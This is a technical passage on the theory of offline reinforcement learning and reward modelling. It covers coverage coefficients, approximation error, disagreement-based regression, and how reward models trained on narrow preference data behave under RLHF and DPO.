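The full theorem also allows part of the comparator's distribution to lie outside the data. For that part, the bound depends on how much the remaining functions differ. The bound holds for every way of dividing the distribution into covered and uncovered parts, so the learning algorithm doesn't need to identify where the covered part ends.

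### A single-policy multiplier on a uniform error

Xie and colleagues measure ε_comp only on the data distribution, but they define ε_real using the distributions of all policies in Π. For each policy π in Π, some function in the class must have a root mean square Bellman error of at most ε_real under every one of those distributions. So although the multiplier in this bound depends only on the comparator, the realizability error it multiplies is the worst case over all policies that the learner might output.

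The proof follows the same steps as the one for planning against the least favorable reward. Let ρ be the largest root mean square Bellman error on the data of any function that the learner keeps for π_c. Then

regret ≤ (√C_B(π_c) · ρ + ε_real)/(1 − γ).

The second term bounds how much the best approximation to the output policy's value can overestimate that value. It therefore depends on accuracy under the output policy's own distribution, which the data may not cover. If the realizability error were known only on the data, the change-of-distribution inequality would reintroduce the factor √C(π̂). Xie and colleagues note that under all-policy coverage, a small realizability error on the data implies a small one under every policy in Π.

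As with reward functions, pessimism about disagreement between candidate value functions does not protect against an error they all share. If that error is large under some policy in Π, ε_real is also large, and the bound can be too large to be useful even for a comparator that the data cover perfectly.

The threshold also contains a term proportional to ε_real², so the learner needs to know a bound on this error. Xie and colleagues leave the case of an unknown error to future work.

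Searching over all policies and functions is impractical, so they also analyze an algorithm that alternates between evaluating the policy pessimistically and changing it slightly. Its estimation error falls only like n^(−1/5), and one of its approximation terms is proportional to ε_real^(2/3), although Golowich and Moitra report that later work improved this exponent. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on offline preference-based reinforcement learning, uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as its base algorithm and supplies the reward function as a separate input. When that input is a fitted reward model, its errors accumulate over the steps. A reward that is 0.01 too high at every step raises a policy's estimated value by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

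Amortila and colleagues point out that the earlier lower bounds for linear features extend to multi-step offline learning when Bellman errors are used to measure coverage. An error of order ε√C can then remain with unlimited data, even if ε is a sup-norm error, but a modified minimax algorithm avoids the multiplier if density ratios are bounded. The coefficient in these lower bounds compares f with the function in the class closest to Tf, instead of with Tf itself. Amortila and colleagues prefer this version for misspecified classes because, for linear functions, it still depends only on the features.

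### Error that grows as a square root

The regret bounds above are proportional to the root mean square approximation error. Golowich and Moitra show that this scaling can fail under single-policy coverage if completeness is assumed only for the greedy backup T, and not for the backup T^π of every policy in some class.

They study linear functions of d features in a problem with H steps. Their inherent Bellman error ε_BE is a sup-norm quantity: for any linear function at one step, some linear function at the previous step is within ε_BE/2 of its greedy backup at every state and action. Their coverage parameter for a policy adds up, over the H steps, the norm of its mean feature vector, measured with the inverse feature covariance of the data. For any comparator, their algorithm's expected regret is at most

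(coverage parameter) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√ε_BE + 1/√n).

Because of the square root, an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 contributes 0.1 before the other factors, and reducing that contribution to 0.01 requires an error of 0.0001. Ordinary value iteration has an error proportional to ε_BE when the data cover the whole state space, as do algorithms that can collect new data. Compared with these, the square root acts like an extra multiplier of 1/√ε_BE, which grows as the approximation improves.

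Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can avoid the square root in general. Even with two features, two steps and four actions, every offline learner has an expected regret of at least order √ε_BE + 1/√n on some problem where the comparator's coverage parameter is bounded by a constant.

A simplified version of their construction has two actions at the second step. The data show that the second feature has a reward weight of 1, but do not show whether the first feature's weight is +1 or −1. In one of the possible states, the actions have the features

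- action 0: (1, 1 + ε/2)
- action 1: (−1, 1 − ε/2).

In another state, the small differences have the opposite sign. The comparator picks each action half the time. Its mean feature vector is (0, 1), which the data cover well, and its reward is 1. A learner that uses only the known weight picks action 0 in the first state to gain ε in the second feature. If the unknown weight is −1, the learner's reward is ε/2, which is 0.995 less than the comparator's when ε = 0.01.

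Choosing at random would solve this problem, but Golowich and Moitra add states where the difference in the second feature is larger, rising in increments of order ε to about √ε. With ε = 0.01, there are about ten increments, and the largest difference is about 0.1. Choosing at random in the states with the largest differences loses an amount of order √ε, so the learner should choose at random when the difference is small and greedily when it is large. But neighboring states are so similar that changing behavior sharply between them exposes the learner to the unknown weight again.

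Their algorithm handles this trade-off by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights before picking the best action. The policy then changes gradually as the features change. Ignoring the dependence on d and H, the completeness error for such policies is of order ε_BE/σ, and the noise itself adds an error of about σ. The sum is smallest at σ = √ε_BE, where both errors are about √ε_BE.

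This result is consistent with the linear dependence in the bound of Xie and colleagues, who assume approximate completeness for the backup of every policy in Π. For linear functions, exact completeness for all policies that depend only on the current state is a much stronger condition than exact completeness for the greedy backup. If every state has at least two different feature vectors, completeness for all these policies requires the transition probabilities to be linear in the features. The comparator in the lower bound is also not the optimal policy. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether a learner could achieve an error proportional to ε_BE when the comparator is optimal.

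### The best possible factor with unlimited data

Bootstrapping can amplify approximation error even when the learner only evaluates one fixed policy and has unlimited data. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) study this case for linear functions in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*. Their approximation factor is the learner's error divided by the error of the best linear function. For ordinary least squares, the factor is 1 when both errors are measured under the data distribution.

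They compare this with least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), a standard method that chooses weights so that the residuals f(s) − r − γf(s′) are uncorrelated with the features in the data. A two-state example shows how LSTD can fail. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. The only feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so every function in the class predicts twice as much value for state 2 as for state 1. The true values are 1.1 and 2, γ is 0.9, and 30% of the data come from state 1.

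| Method | Prediction for state 1 | Prediction for state 2 | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the true values | 1.01 | 2.02 | 0.052 |
| LSTD | 1.75 | 3.50 | 1.30 |

The factor is about 25 because the completeness error is large. The backup of the LSTD solution is 2.45 in state 1 and 3.35 in state 2, and its distance from the nearest function in the class is 0.40. Poor coverage is not the cause, since the mean-square density ratio for a policy that starts in state 1 is only 1.19. If a third of the data came from state 1, LSTD's equation would not determine the weight.

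Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári prove that LSTD's factor is at most

√(1 + (γK/σ)²).

K measures how much a function can grow when the learner looks one step ahead and then finds the closest linear function, and σ measures how far LSTD's equations are from losing their unique solution. In the example, σ is about 0.013 and the bound is about 80. For data-averaged error, there are also proven lower bounds that match this expression up to constants, for certain ranges of these quantities, when the data may miss some states or the learner sees only the features of each state. For sup-norm error, the best factor a learner can achieve from features alone is of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the data reach every state.

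If the data reach every state and the learner can tell the states apart, the best factor is 1 for both kinds of error. With unlimited data, the learner can estimate all rewards and transition probabilities, calculate the true values and find the linear function closest to them. It could do this in the two-state example. In a large problem, this requires enough data about every state, a requirement that function approximation is meant to avoid.

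### What remains when there is only one step

Setting γ = 0 turns each of these problems into reward learning. The backup Tf is then the true reward for every f, so the Bellman error is the reward error, and ε_comp equals ε_real. The variance term that biased the squared residual disappears, and the minimax algorithm becomes ordinary least squares. The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) is 1, and the regret inequality reduces to the one for a greedy learner with a fitted reward.

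The square root also disappears in one-step problems. For a linear reward model with sup-norm error ε, the pessimistic learner described earlier has regret proportional to ε, with a factor that depends on the comparator's feature coverage. One-step problems still have the coverage multiplier and still require accuracy under the output policy.

A reward model that scores complete responses avoids the problems caused by bootstrapping. A value function that predicts the final reward from a partial response may not avoid them if the learner trains it on its own predictions one token later. In text generation, appending a given token to a partial response always leads to the same next state, so the variance term is zero and the learner can minimize the squared residual directly, without a second function g. Completeness then matters only for methods that repeatedly fit a new function to the backup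 of the previous one, such as fitted Q-iteration. Chen and Jiang bound the approximation error of that method by 2√C · ε_comp/(1 − γ)².

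## Disagreement-based regression, which removes the multiplier

Pessimism can make the multiplier on the approximation error depend only on the comparator, but it doesn't remove the multiplier. Amortila and colleagues remove it with disagreement-based regression, which changes how the learner fits the function. The approximation term then stays proportional to ε however large the coverage coefficient is, provided that ε is a sup-norm error and density ratios are bounded.

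The setting is regression on inputs x with numerical labels y. In reward learning, x is a prompt with a response, y is a rating, and the mean of y given x is the true reward r(x). The learner has a finite function class and fits a function to n examples from the data distribution. This function is then evaluated on a test distribution unknown to the learner, such as the responses of some policy. No input is more than C times as likely under the test distribution as under the data distribution. All labels and functions are at most 1 in absolute value, and the class contains a function f̄ within ε of r at every input.

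### How least squares picks the wrong function

With probability at least 1 − δ, least squares has a mean squared error on the data of at most 3ε² + 56 log(|F|/δ)/(3n). Moving to the test distribution multiplies this by at most C, which gives the bound from the first section, a constant times

C ε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n.

With unlimited data, the bound is exactly Cε², because least squares then fits the data at least as well as f̄. But f̄ has a squared error of at most ε² under every distribution, so the class contains a function that avoids the factor C. The factor therefore comes from which function least squares chooses.

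Amortila and colleagues use a class of two functions to show that the error of least squares can come arbitrarily close to Cε². Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is a fair coin flip, so r = 1/2 everywhere. The function f̄ is too high by ε everywhere. The other function, f_bad, is correct except on the first 1/C of the inputs, where it is too high by slightly less than √C · ε. The table uses ε = 0.1 and C = 25, so √C · ε = 0.5, and makes f_bad too high by 0.49 on those inputs.

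| Function | Error on the first 4% of inputs | Error on the other 96% | Mean squared error on the data | Mean squared error on the first 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̄ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| f_bad | 0.49 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

With enough data, least squares selects f_bad because its squared error on the data is 0.0004 lower. If the test distribution contains only the first 4% of inputs, its squared error is 0.24, which approaches 0.25 as the error of f_bad on those inputs approaches 0.5.

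Some other remedies do not solve the problem. The star algorithm, which can return a weighted average of two functions, would weight f_bad and f̄ equally if f_bad were too high by exactly 0.5. The average would then be 0.3 too high on the first 4%, for a squared error of 0.09. Minimizing the largest residual would select f̄ if the labels had no noise, but preference labels are noisy 0s and 1s, and this noise can mislead the method even when there is only one input. If the label is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, the correct prediction of 1/4 has a largest residual of 3/4, while a prediction of 1/2 has a largest residual of 1/2, so the method selects 1/2.

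Weighting each example by its density ratio would also help, but the learner would have to know the test distribution before fitting.

### Comparing functions only where they differ

In the example, f_bad wins because small gains on 96% of the inputs make up for a large error on the rest. Disagreement-based regression ignores inputs where two functions nearly agree, so these small gains no longer count. For a threshold τ, it scores f against g by

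D(f, g) = average over the data of W(x) · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

where W(x) is 1 if |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. It returns the function r̂ whose highest score against any g in the class is lowest:

r̂ minimizes, over f, the maximum over g of D(f, g).

Subtracting the loss of g is necessary because each pair of functions has its own region of disagreement. Without the subtraction, a function would score badly merely because it disagreed with some g on many inputs or on inputs with noisy labels.

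In the example, take τ = 3ε = 0.3. The two functions differ by 0.1 on 96% of the inputs, which the algorithm ignores, and by 0.39 on the first 4%. With unlimited data,

D(f_bad, f̄) = 0.04 × (0.49² − 0.1²) ≈ 0.0092.

The score in the other direction is −0.0092, and every function scores 0 against itself. The highest scores are therefore 0.0092 for f_bad and 0 for f̄, so the algorithm returns f̄.

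The algorithm does not always find the best function. If f_bad were too high by only 0.35 on the first 4%, the functions would differ by 0.25 there, which is below the threshold. Both would have a highest score of 0, so it could return either. The squared test error could then be about 0.12 instead of 0.01.

### The non-negativity lemma

The proof rests on a lemma about unlimited data. If τ ≥ 2ε, then for every f in the class

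D(f, f̄) ≥ (τ² − 2τε) · P(|f(x) − f̄(x)| ≥ τ) ≥ 0.

To prove this, fix an input x where f and f̄ differ by at least τ.

1. The mean of (f(x) − y)² is (f(x) − r(x))² plus the variance of the label. The same variance appears in the mean loss of f̄, so it cancels, and the mean difference in loss is (f(x) − r(x))² − (f̄(x) − r(x))².
2. Since f̄(x) is within ε of r(x), the distance from f(x) to r(x) is at least τ − ε, which is at least ε.
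3. The difference in step 1 is therefore at least (τ − ε)² − ε² = τ² − 2τε, which is not negative when τ ≥ 2ε.

Averaging over the inputs where the functions differ by at least τ gives the lemma.

The inequality holds at each such input separately, so a function cannot offset a large error at one input with better accuracy at others, the way f_bad does under least squares.

### From the lemma to the error bound

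We assume unlimited data and τ = 3ε. Swapping f and g changes the sign of D, so by the lemma f̄ scores at most 0 against every function. The highest score of r̂ is no greater than that of f̄, so D(r̂, f̄) ≤ 0. But by the lemma, this score would be positive if r̂ and f̄ differed by 3ε or more on a set of inputs with positive probability. So they differ by less than 3ε at almost every input from the data distribution, and r̂ is within 4ε of the true reward there. Because the density ratio is bounded, the test distribution has no probability outside these inputs, so the squared test error is at most 16ε², whatever the value of C.

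For finite data, Amortila and colleagues show that the variance of each term in D(f, f̄) is at most 12 times its mean when τ ≥ 3ε. This lets them prove an error that falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over the data of

(r̂(x) − r(x))² − ε², counted only where |r̂(x) − r(x)| ≥ 4ε,

is at most 160 log(2|F|/δ)/(3n). On the test distribution, errors below 4ε contribute at most 16ε², and larger errors contribute at most another ε² plus C times this quantity. The squared test error is therefore at most

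17ε² + C · 160 log(2|F|/δ)/(3n).

So the share of the data on which r̂ is wrong by 4ε or more is at most about 3.6 log(2|F|/δ)/(nε²), which goes to zero as n grows. Least squares has no such guarantee. In the example, its error is 0.49, nearly 5ε, on 4% of the data, no matter how many examples the learner collects.

Because of the constant 17, the new bound is lower than Cε², the worst case for least squares with unlimited data, only if C exceeds about 17. In the example with C = 25, the new bound is 0.17 instead of 0.25. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, least squares can still reach 0.25, but the new approximation term is about 0.0004.

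A threshold of 2ε reduces the constant to 10, but the estimation term then falls only as C/√n. Amortila and colleagues don't know the best possible constant, or whether reducing the constant must make the estimation term fall more slowly.

### Choosing the threshold without knowing ε

The learner usually doesn't know ε, so Amortila and colleagues also give an adaptive version. It tries thresholds that are powers of two, up to 1. For each threshold, it keeps the functions whose highest score is close to zero. It then finds the smallest threshold for which some function survives at that threshold and at every larger one, and returns such a function.

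This works because f̄ survives at every threshold of at least 3ε. The selected threshold is therefore no larger than the smallest power of two above 3ε, which is less than 6ε, and the returned function has also survived at that power of two. The approximation term is then at most (7ε)² + ε² = 50ε², so doubling the threshold each time can make the bound about three times larger.

The smallest threshold tried also depends on the sample size. With a million functions, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples, it is about 0.1, so these data cannot support a guarantee much finer than that.

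The selected threshold is not an estimate of ε. If the class contains a single function, that function survives at every threshold, so the algorithm selects the smallest threshold even if the function is badly wrong.

### Greedy and pessimistic policies after the new fit

In one-step problems with ratings and unlimited data, the fitted reward is within 4ε of the true reward on every response that the data distribution can produce. If the greedy policy and the comparator use only such responses, the greedy policy's regret is at most 8ε. With finite data, the estimation error is still multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the output policy.

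Pessimism can remove this dependence too. Amortila and colleagues do not analyze this combination, but it follows from their theorem. For any policy π, errors below 4ε contribute at most 4ε to the mean absolute error. Applying the change-of-distribution inequality to the larger errors gives

E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ 4ε + √(57 · C(π) · log(2|F|/δ)/n),

where C(π) is the mean-square density ratio. Suppose the learner subtracts only the square-root term from each policy's fitted value. The three-step argument for pessimistic choice then gives

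regret ≤ 8ε + 2√(57 · C(π_c) · log(2|F|/δ)/n).

The penalty leaves out approximation error. Such a penalty eventually fails after an ordinary fit, but with disagreement-based regression the allowance for approximation error is 4ε for every policy, so adding it wouldn't change which policy has the highest penalized value. The learner still needs the data policy's probabilities to compute C(π).

### The result for offline reinforcement learning

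Amortila and colleagues add the same filter W to the standard minimax algorithm for value functions and change nothing else. They assume that some function in the class is within ε of its own Bellman backup at every state and action, and that the backup of every function in the class is within ε of some function in the class. The regret is then at most a constant times

ε/(1 − γ) + (1/(1 − γ)) · √(C log(|F|/δ)/n),

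where γ is the discount factor. For the standard algorithm, the first term is ε√C/(1 − γ).

The proof treats the backup of each function as a separate regression target. With unlimited data, the fitted value function, which corresponds to r̂, has a Bellman error of at most 4ε wherever there is data. The regret inequality adds one such error for the comparator and one for the output policy, so the approximation term is at most 8ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, C = 25 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.8, compared with about 2.8 from Xie and Jiang's bound for the standard algorithm.

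The estimation term still depends on all-policy coverage, because C is the largest density ratio over the same policies as for the standard algorithm. The theorem therefore requires a dataset that covers more than the optimal policy.

Like the state-by-state estimation described in the previous section, disagreement-based regression avoids the multiplier. But the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the function class, not on the number of states. Amortila and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that collect their own data, provided that some distribution has bounded density ratios for all greedy policies. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution.

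### Why feature coverage is not enough

The proof shows that r̂ is accurate on inputs that the data distribution can produce, but feature coverage allows a policy to use other inputs. In the earlier example, three responses have detail levels of 0, 0.1 and 1.1, and the data contain only the first two. The line that fits the data exactly has slope 0.01, but a line with slope −0.39 is also within ε = 0.02 of all three true rewards. The two lines differ by only 0.02 on the first two responses, so the filter with τ = 0.06 ignores all the data and cannot separate the lines, even though they differ by 0.42 on the third response.

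No other method could solve this problem either. The first two rewards are 0 and 0.001. If all three rewards lie within 0.02 of some line, the third could be anywhere from −0.429 to 0.451. Whatever policy a learner chooses, its regret is at least 0.22 at one of these two extremes. The density ratio is infinite, but the feature coverage coefficient of moving from the second response to the third is only 10, and this regret is still 11 times ε.

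The previous section's lower bounds for multi-step problems also measure coverage without density ratios, using a transfer coefficient that compares Bellman errors under a policy with those on the data. This coefficient never exceeds the largest density ratio and can be finite when that ratio is infinite, so the lower bounds do not contradict the guarantee for the filtered algorithm.

### Why data-averaged error is not enough

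The guarantee also fails if ε is only an error averaged over the data. Suppose the class contains only f_bad, so a learner that must return a function from the class has to return f_bad. The root mean square error of f_bad is 0.098 on the data but 0.49 on the first 4% of inputs, √C = 5 times as large. The lower bound of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, extends the conclusion to learners that may output any policy.

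Removing the multiplier is therefore useful only if the sup-norm error is not much larger than the data-averaged error. The new method's approximation term is about 4.1 times the sup-norm error, and the term it replaces is √C times the data-averaged error. For C = 10,000, the new method's term is smaller if the sup-norm error is less than about 24 times the data-averaged error. For C = 25, the limit is about 1.2 times. A reward class that is accurate on ordinary text but badly wrong on a few unusual responses would not meet this condition.

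### The cost of computing the fit

Amortila and colleagues know of no efficient way to run the algorithm. A class of a million functions has about 500 billion pairs to compare. For a neural network, the filter makes the objective jump whenever a change in the weights moves an input across the threshold, so gradient methods do not apply directly. The theorem covers only finite classes, although Amortila and colleagues expect it can be extended. They report no experiments and leave open how often amplification causes serious errors in practice.

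More practical methods exist for classes with known structure, such as the modified regression for linear models in *Beyond Least Squares*. For kernel methods, Maran and Szepesvári study a learner that chooses its own inputs, divides the input space into regions and fits each region separately, so an approximation error in one region affects only predictions there. Under conditions on the kernel, the misspecification term no longer includes a factor that grows with the kernel's complexity, up to logarithms.

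### What Bradley–Terry comparisons would require

Annotators usually give preferences instead of ratings. Amortila and colleagues leave extensions to other loss functions for future work, but a learner can keep the squared loss by predicting preference probabilities. The input is then a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and the label is 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. A reward function f predicts the probability σ(f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)).

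If f̄ is within ε of the true reward, its reward differences are off by at most 2ε. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the probabilities predicted from f̄ are off by at most ε/2. The original theorem therefore applies with ε/2 in place of ε. With unlimited data, the fitted probabilities are within 2ε of the true ones on every pair that the data distribution can produce. Converting probabilities back to reward differences multiplies the error by up to κ = 2 + eᴹ + e⁻ᴹ, where M is the largest allowed reward difference.

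The usual logistic loss needs a new version of the lemma. Let the filter keep pairs on which f and f̄ differ by at least τ in their reward differences. On such a pair, f is off by at least τ − 2ε, so its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least (τ − 2ε)²/(2κ). The expected loss of f̄ exceeds the minimum by at most ε²/2. The score of f against f̄ is therefore positive if

τ > ε(2 + √κ).

The rest of the unlimited-data argument does not change, and reward differences are off by at most τ + 2ε, which is just over ε(4 + √κ). The table shows both factors.

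| Largest reward difference M | Squared loss on probabilities | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10ε | 6.3ε |
| 2 | 19ε | 7.1ε |
| 4 | 113ε | 12ε |
| 6 | 811ε | 24ε |

These factors depend on the range of rewards, not on coverage. With finite data, the logistic version would also need a variance bound like the one for squared loss.

Coverage must now refer to pairs of responses. If the two responses in each pair come independently from the data policy, the density ratio of a pair is the product of the two responses' ratios. As with DPO, the analysis can avoid this product by comparing each response separately with a random third response from the data policy, but it then counts the approximation error twice. If annotators see only selected pairs, there may be no third response to connect the two.

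Sup-norm error also appears in theory for KL-penalized objectives like those used in RLHF. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a learner that collects its own data and observes numerical rewards. Its main guarantees assume that the learner knows a bound on the approximation error and adds that bound to an exploration bonus. Applying the analysis to a fixed set of comparisons would require replacing both the numerical rewards and the exploration.

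## Reward models trained on narrow preference data

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons between responses from one language model, all similar in style and written for a few kinds of task. The developer then optimizes a policy against this reward model, and the policy begins to produce other kinds of response. The bounds described so far multiply the reward model's error on its data by a coverage coefficient, but the developer can measure only some of what is needed to apply them.

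### What a developer can measure

Held-out comparisons measure how often the reward model ranks a pair as the annotator did. The bounds instead use the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) points out that developers typically cannot observe this error from preference labels.

A second label for each held-out pair helps. Let p̂ be the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first response, p the true probability, and Y₁ and Y₂ the labels (1 or 0) of two randomly chosen annotators. If the labels are independent given the pair, then

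E[(p̂ − Y₁)(p̂ − Y₂)] = (p̂ − p)².

The average of this product over held-out pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, excluding label noise. This error includes both estimation and approximation error, but only for pairs like those in the dataset.

A developer can often compute density ratios to the reference model, but these measure coverage only if that model wrote the compared responses. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a three-response problem in which other sources wrote the responses and a poor response appears in the data only once. For any number of comparisons, DPO and several related methods lose more than 0.15 with a probability of at least about 10%. The loss comes from one unlucky label, so it is estimation error, and a small divergence from the reference model does not prevent it.

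Even when the probabilities are known, C(π) is hard to estimate because a sample may miss the few enormous ratios that can dominate the average. The KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower bound, C(π) ≥ exp(KL), because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. A KL divergence of 10 implies that C(π) is at least 22,000 and that the multiplier √C(π) is at least 148.

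Tang and colleagues also bound √C(π) by the product of two factors, one for changes in prompts and one for changes in responses. Suppose 2% of the prompts in the preference data concern programming, compared with 40% of the prompts the policy will receive, and nothing else about the prompts changes. The prompt factor is then √(0.4²/0.02 + 0.6²/0.98), or about 2.9. It would be infinite if the data contained no programming prompts. A KL penalty limits only the response factor.

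The developer cannot use the original data to measure the approximation error for responses outside it, and so needs labels for responses from the policy or a similar source.

### Why high held-out accuracy is not enough

*From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's prediction quality on its training distribution and under the optimized policy. This gap can be large even when held-out accuracy is high. If one in a thousand held-out pairs contains a response of the type the policy later adopts, a reward model that misranks every such pair loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain two such pairs on average, with a 13.5% chance of containing none.

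Accuracy also ignores the size of an error. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, the pair counts as one mistake whether the fitted difference is 0.1 or 10. But the size of the error strongly affects how the policy responds to it. The book therefore recommends monitoring examples with extreme rewards as well as accuracy. It also warns that high overall accuracy can hide systematic failures for some prompts or a minority of annotators.

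### How density ratios grow with length

A language model writes one token at a time, so the density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios at its tokens. Suppose the reference model picks a punctuation mark with probability 1/11 at every position, while the optimized policy never picks one but keeps the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Every token the policy picks is then 1.1 times as likely as under the reference model. Every 100-token response from the policy therefore has a density ratio of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so C(π) is also about 13,800 and the multiplier is about 117. With a data-averaged error of 0.01, the bound on the error in the policy's mean reward would be 1.17, which is useless if rewards range from 0 to 1.

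The table shows the multiplier √C(π) for other ratios and lengths.

| Ratio at every token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1.05 | 11 | 198,000 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 22 billion |

Real policies change the probabilities of some tokens a lot and most hardly at all, but the per-trajectory coefficient from the section on general reward classes depends only on the product of the per-token density ratios. Best-of-N sampling avoids the exponential growth because its density ratio never exceeds N.

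### When a smaller coefficient can be trusted

Coefficients that depend on the reward class can be much smaller. Suppose the reward model is linear in the number of punctuation marks, and both responses in each pair come from the reference model. The difference between their counts then has a variance of 2 × 100 × (1/11) × (10/11), or about 16.5. The policy's count is 9.1 below the reference model's average, so its feature coverage coefficient is 9.1/√16.5, or about 2.2. The bound on this coefficient from density ratios is 83. The coefficient grows with the square root of the length, so it is only 5 for 500 tokens.

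Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a similar coefficient, based on feature covariances, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They note that this coefficient may grow only polynomially with the distance between two policies' weights, while a general bound on the density ratio grows exponentially.

The smaller coefficient is reliable only if some function in the class is also accurate on the policy's responses. Suppose the true reward is linear in the number of punctuation marks, except that a response with none is worth 1 less. The reference model writes such a response once in 13,800 attempts, so a linear function that ignores the drop has a data-averaged error of only 0.0085. Its error under the policy is 1, about 117 times as large. An estimate based on the coefficient of 2.2 would have been about 0.03.

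A dataset of 10,000 responses would contain 0.7 unpunctuated ones on average, so a good fit to it is almost no evidence that the reward model scores unpunctuated responses accurately. But a few dozen comparisons between punctuated and unpunctuated responses would probably reveal a drop of this size.

### Adding comparisons from a broader distribution

Let μ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the original comparisons, and ν a broader one. If a fraction α of the comparisons comes from ν, the new data distribution is (1 − α)μ + αν. It gives every response at least α times its probability under ν, so a policy's density ratio to the new data is at most 1/α times its ratio to ν. Since C(π) is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses,

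C(π) ≤ C′/α,

where C′ is the policy's coefficient with ν as the data distribution. For α = 5% and C′ = 4, C(π) is at most 80 and the multiplier is at most about 9, however poorly the original data cover the policy. For policies that the original data already cover, the coefficient rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α), or about 5%.

Some of the new pairs should contain one response from each source, so that the comparisons connect the two groups.

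Adding new comparisons also changes the best fit in the reward class. Suppose answers of 200 and 300 words have a true reward of 0.5, and answers of 100 and 400 words have a true reward of 0. The reward class contains only linear functions of length. The original comparisons are between 100 and 200 words, and the new ones, which make up a share α of the data, are between 300 and 400. If the learner fits reward differences by least squares with unlimited data, the fitted reward has a slope of 0.5 − α per 100 words.

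| Fraction α of new pairs | Fitted change per 100 words | Error on original pairs | Error on new pairs | Length with the highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 400 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 400 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

With α = 0.2, the multiplier for a policy that always writes 400 words falls from infinity to √10, or about 3.2, but the root mean square error on the data rises from 0 to 0.4. The greedy policy still chooses the wrong length, as it does with every other mixture in the table.

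Adding the square of the length to the reward class solves the problem. The larger class fits both kinds of pair exactly and correctly ranks 200 and 300 words as tied for first, although nobody compared them. The developer still needs the broader data, because the original pairs provide only one reward difference, which cannot determine two weights.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

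The developer can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Kim and colleagues analyze on-policy DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, an annotator compares them, and the learner runs DPO on the new batch. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target and covers it better, which makes the next batch more informative.

Let R bound the distance between the target policy's weights and the reference policy's, and let C be the worst coverage coefficient of the target within that distance. Offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to estimate the weights to within ε. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), ignoring dimension and logarithmic factors. With R = 5, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. Both methods need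 about C comparisons before they can learn anything useful.

The theorem assumes that

- annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model
- the policy class is linear in known features and contains the target policy
- the target policy's responses vary in every feature direction
- the coverage coefficient satisfies a mild growth condition.

The comparison with offline learning therefore concerns estimation error. Kim and colleagues say that a policy class that doesn't contain the target policy would add an error term.

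In a second version, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that covers every feature direction. This is the mixture above with α = 1/2. This version removes the third assumption and the dependence on C, and needs only two rounds.

If the reward class is misspecified, repeated refitting may never converge. In the length example, if the learner uses only the newest batch, comparisons of short answers lead to a policy that writes long ones, comparisons of long answers lead back to short ones, and the cycle repeats. If refitting does converge, the data are the policy's own responses, so its coverage coefficient is 1. The comparator's coefficient may still be large, because a policy that has converged on one kind of answer seldom writes better answers of another kind.

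The choice of annotator for the new responses also matters. Kim and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the annotator. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes over a fixed dataset. This supports using fresh responses, but the policy converges to the preferences of whatever labels them, so new labels from a narrow reward model would repeat its errors.

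For the online learner described in the previous section, which observes numerical rewards, Hong and colleagues bound the regret in penalized value. With a KL penalty of strength β, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1/β) · (complexity term + T ζ²),

where ζ is the sup-norm approximation error. The complexity term grows only logarithmically with T if the reward class is simple enough, so misspecification eventually costs about ζ²/β per round, with no coverage coefficient. For ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.025, ignoring constants.

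The error appears squared because the penalized value is nearly flat around its optimum. With β = 0.01, however, the loss is 0.25, which is worse than the 2ζ = 0.1 in true reward that a greedy learner would lose if it found the closest function in the class. Hong and colleagues leave to future work the case where misspecification is measured only on the policy's own responses.

### Experiments on estimation error

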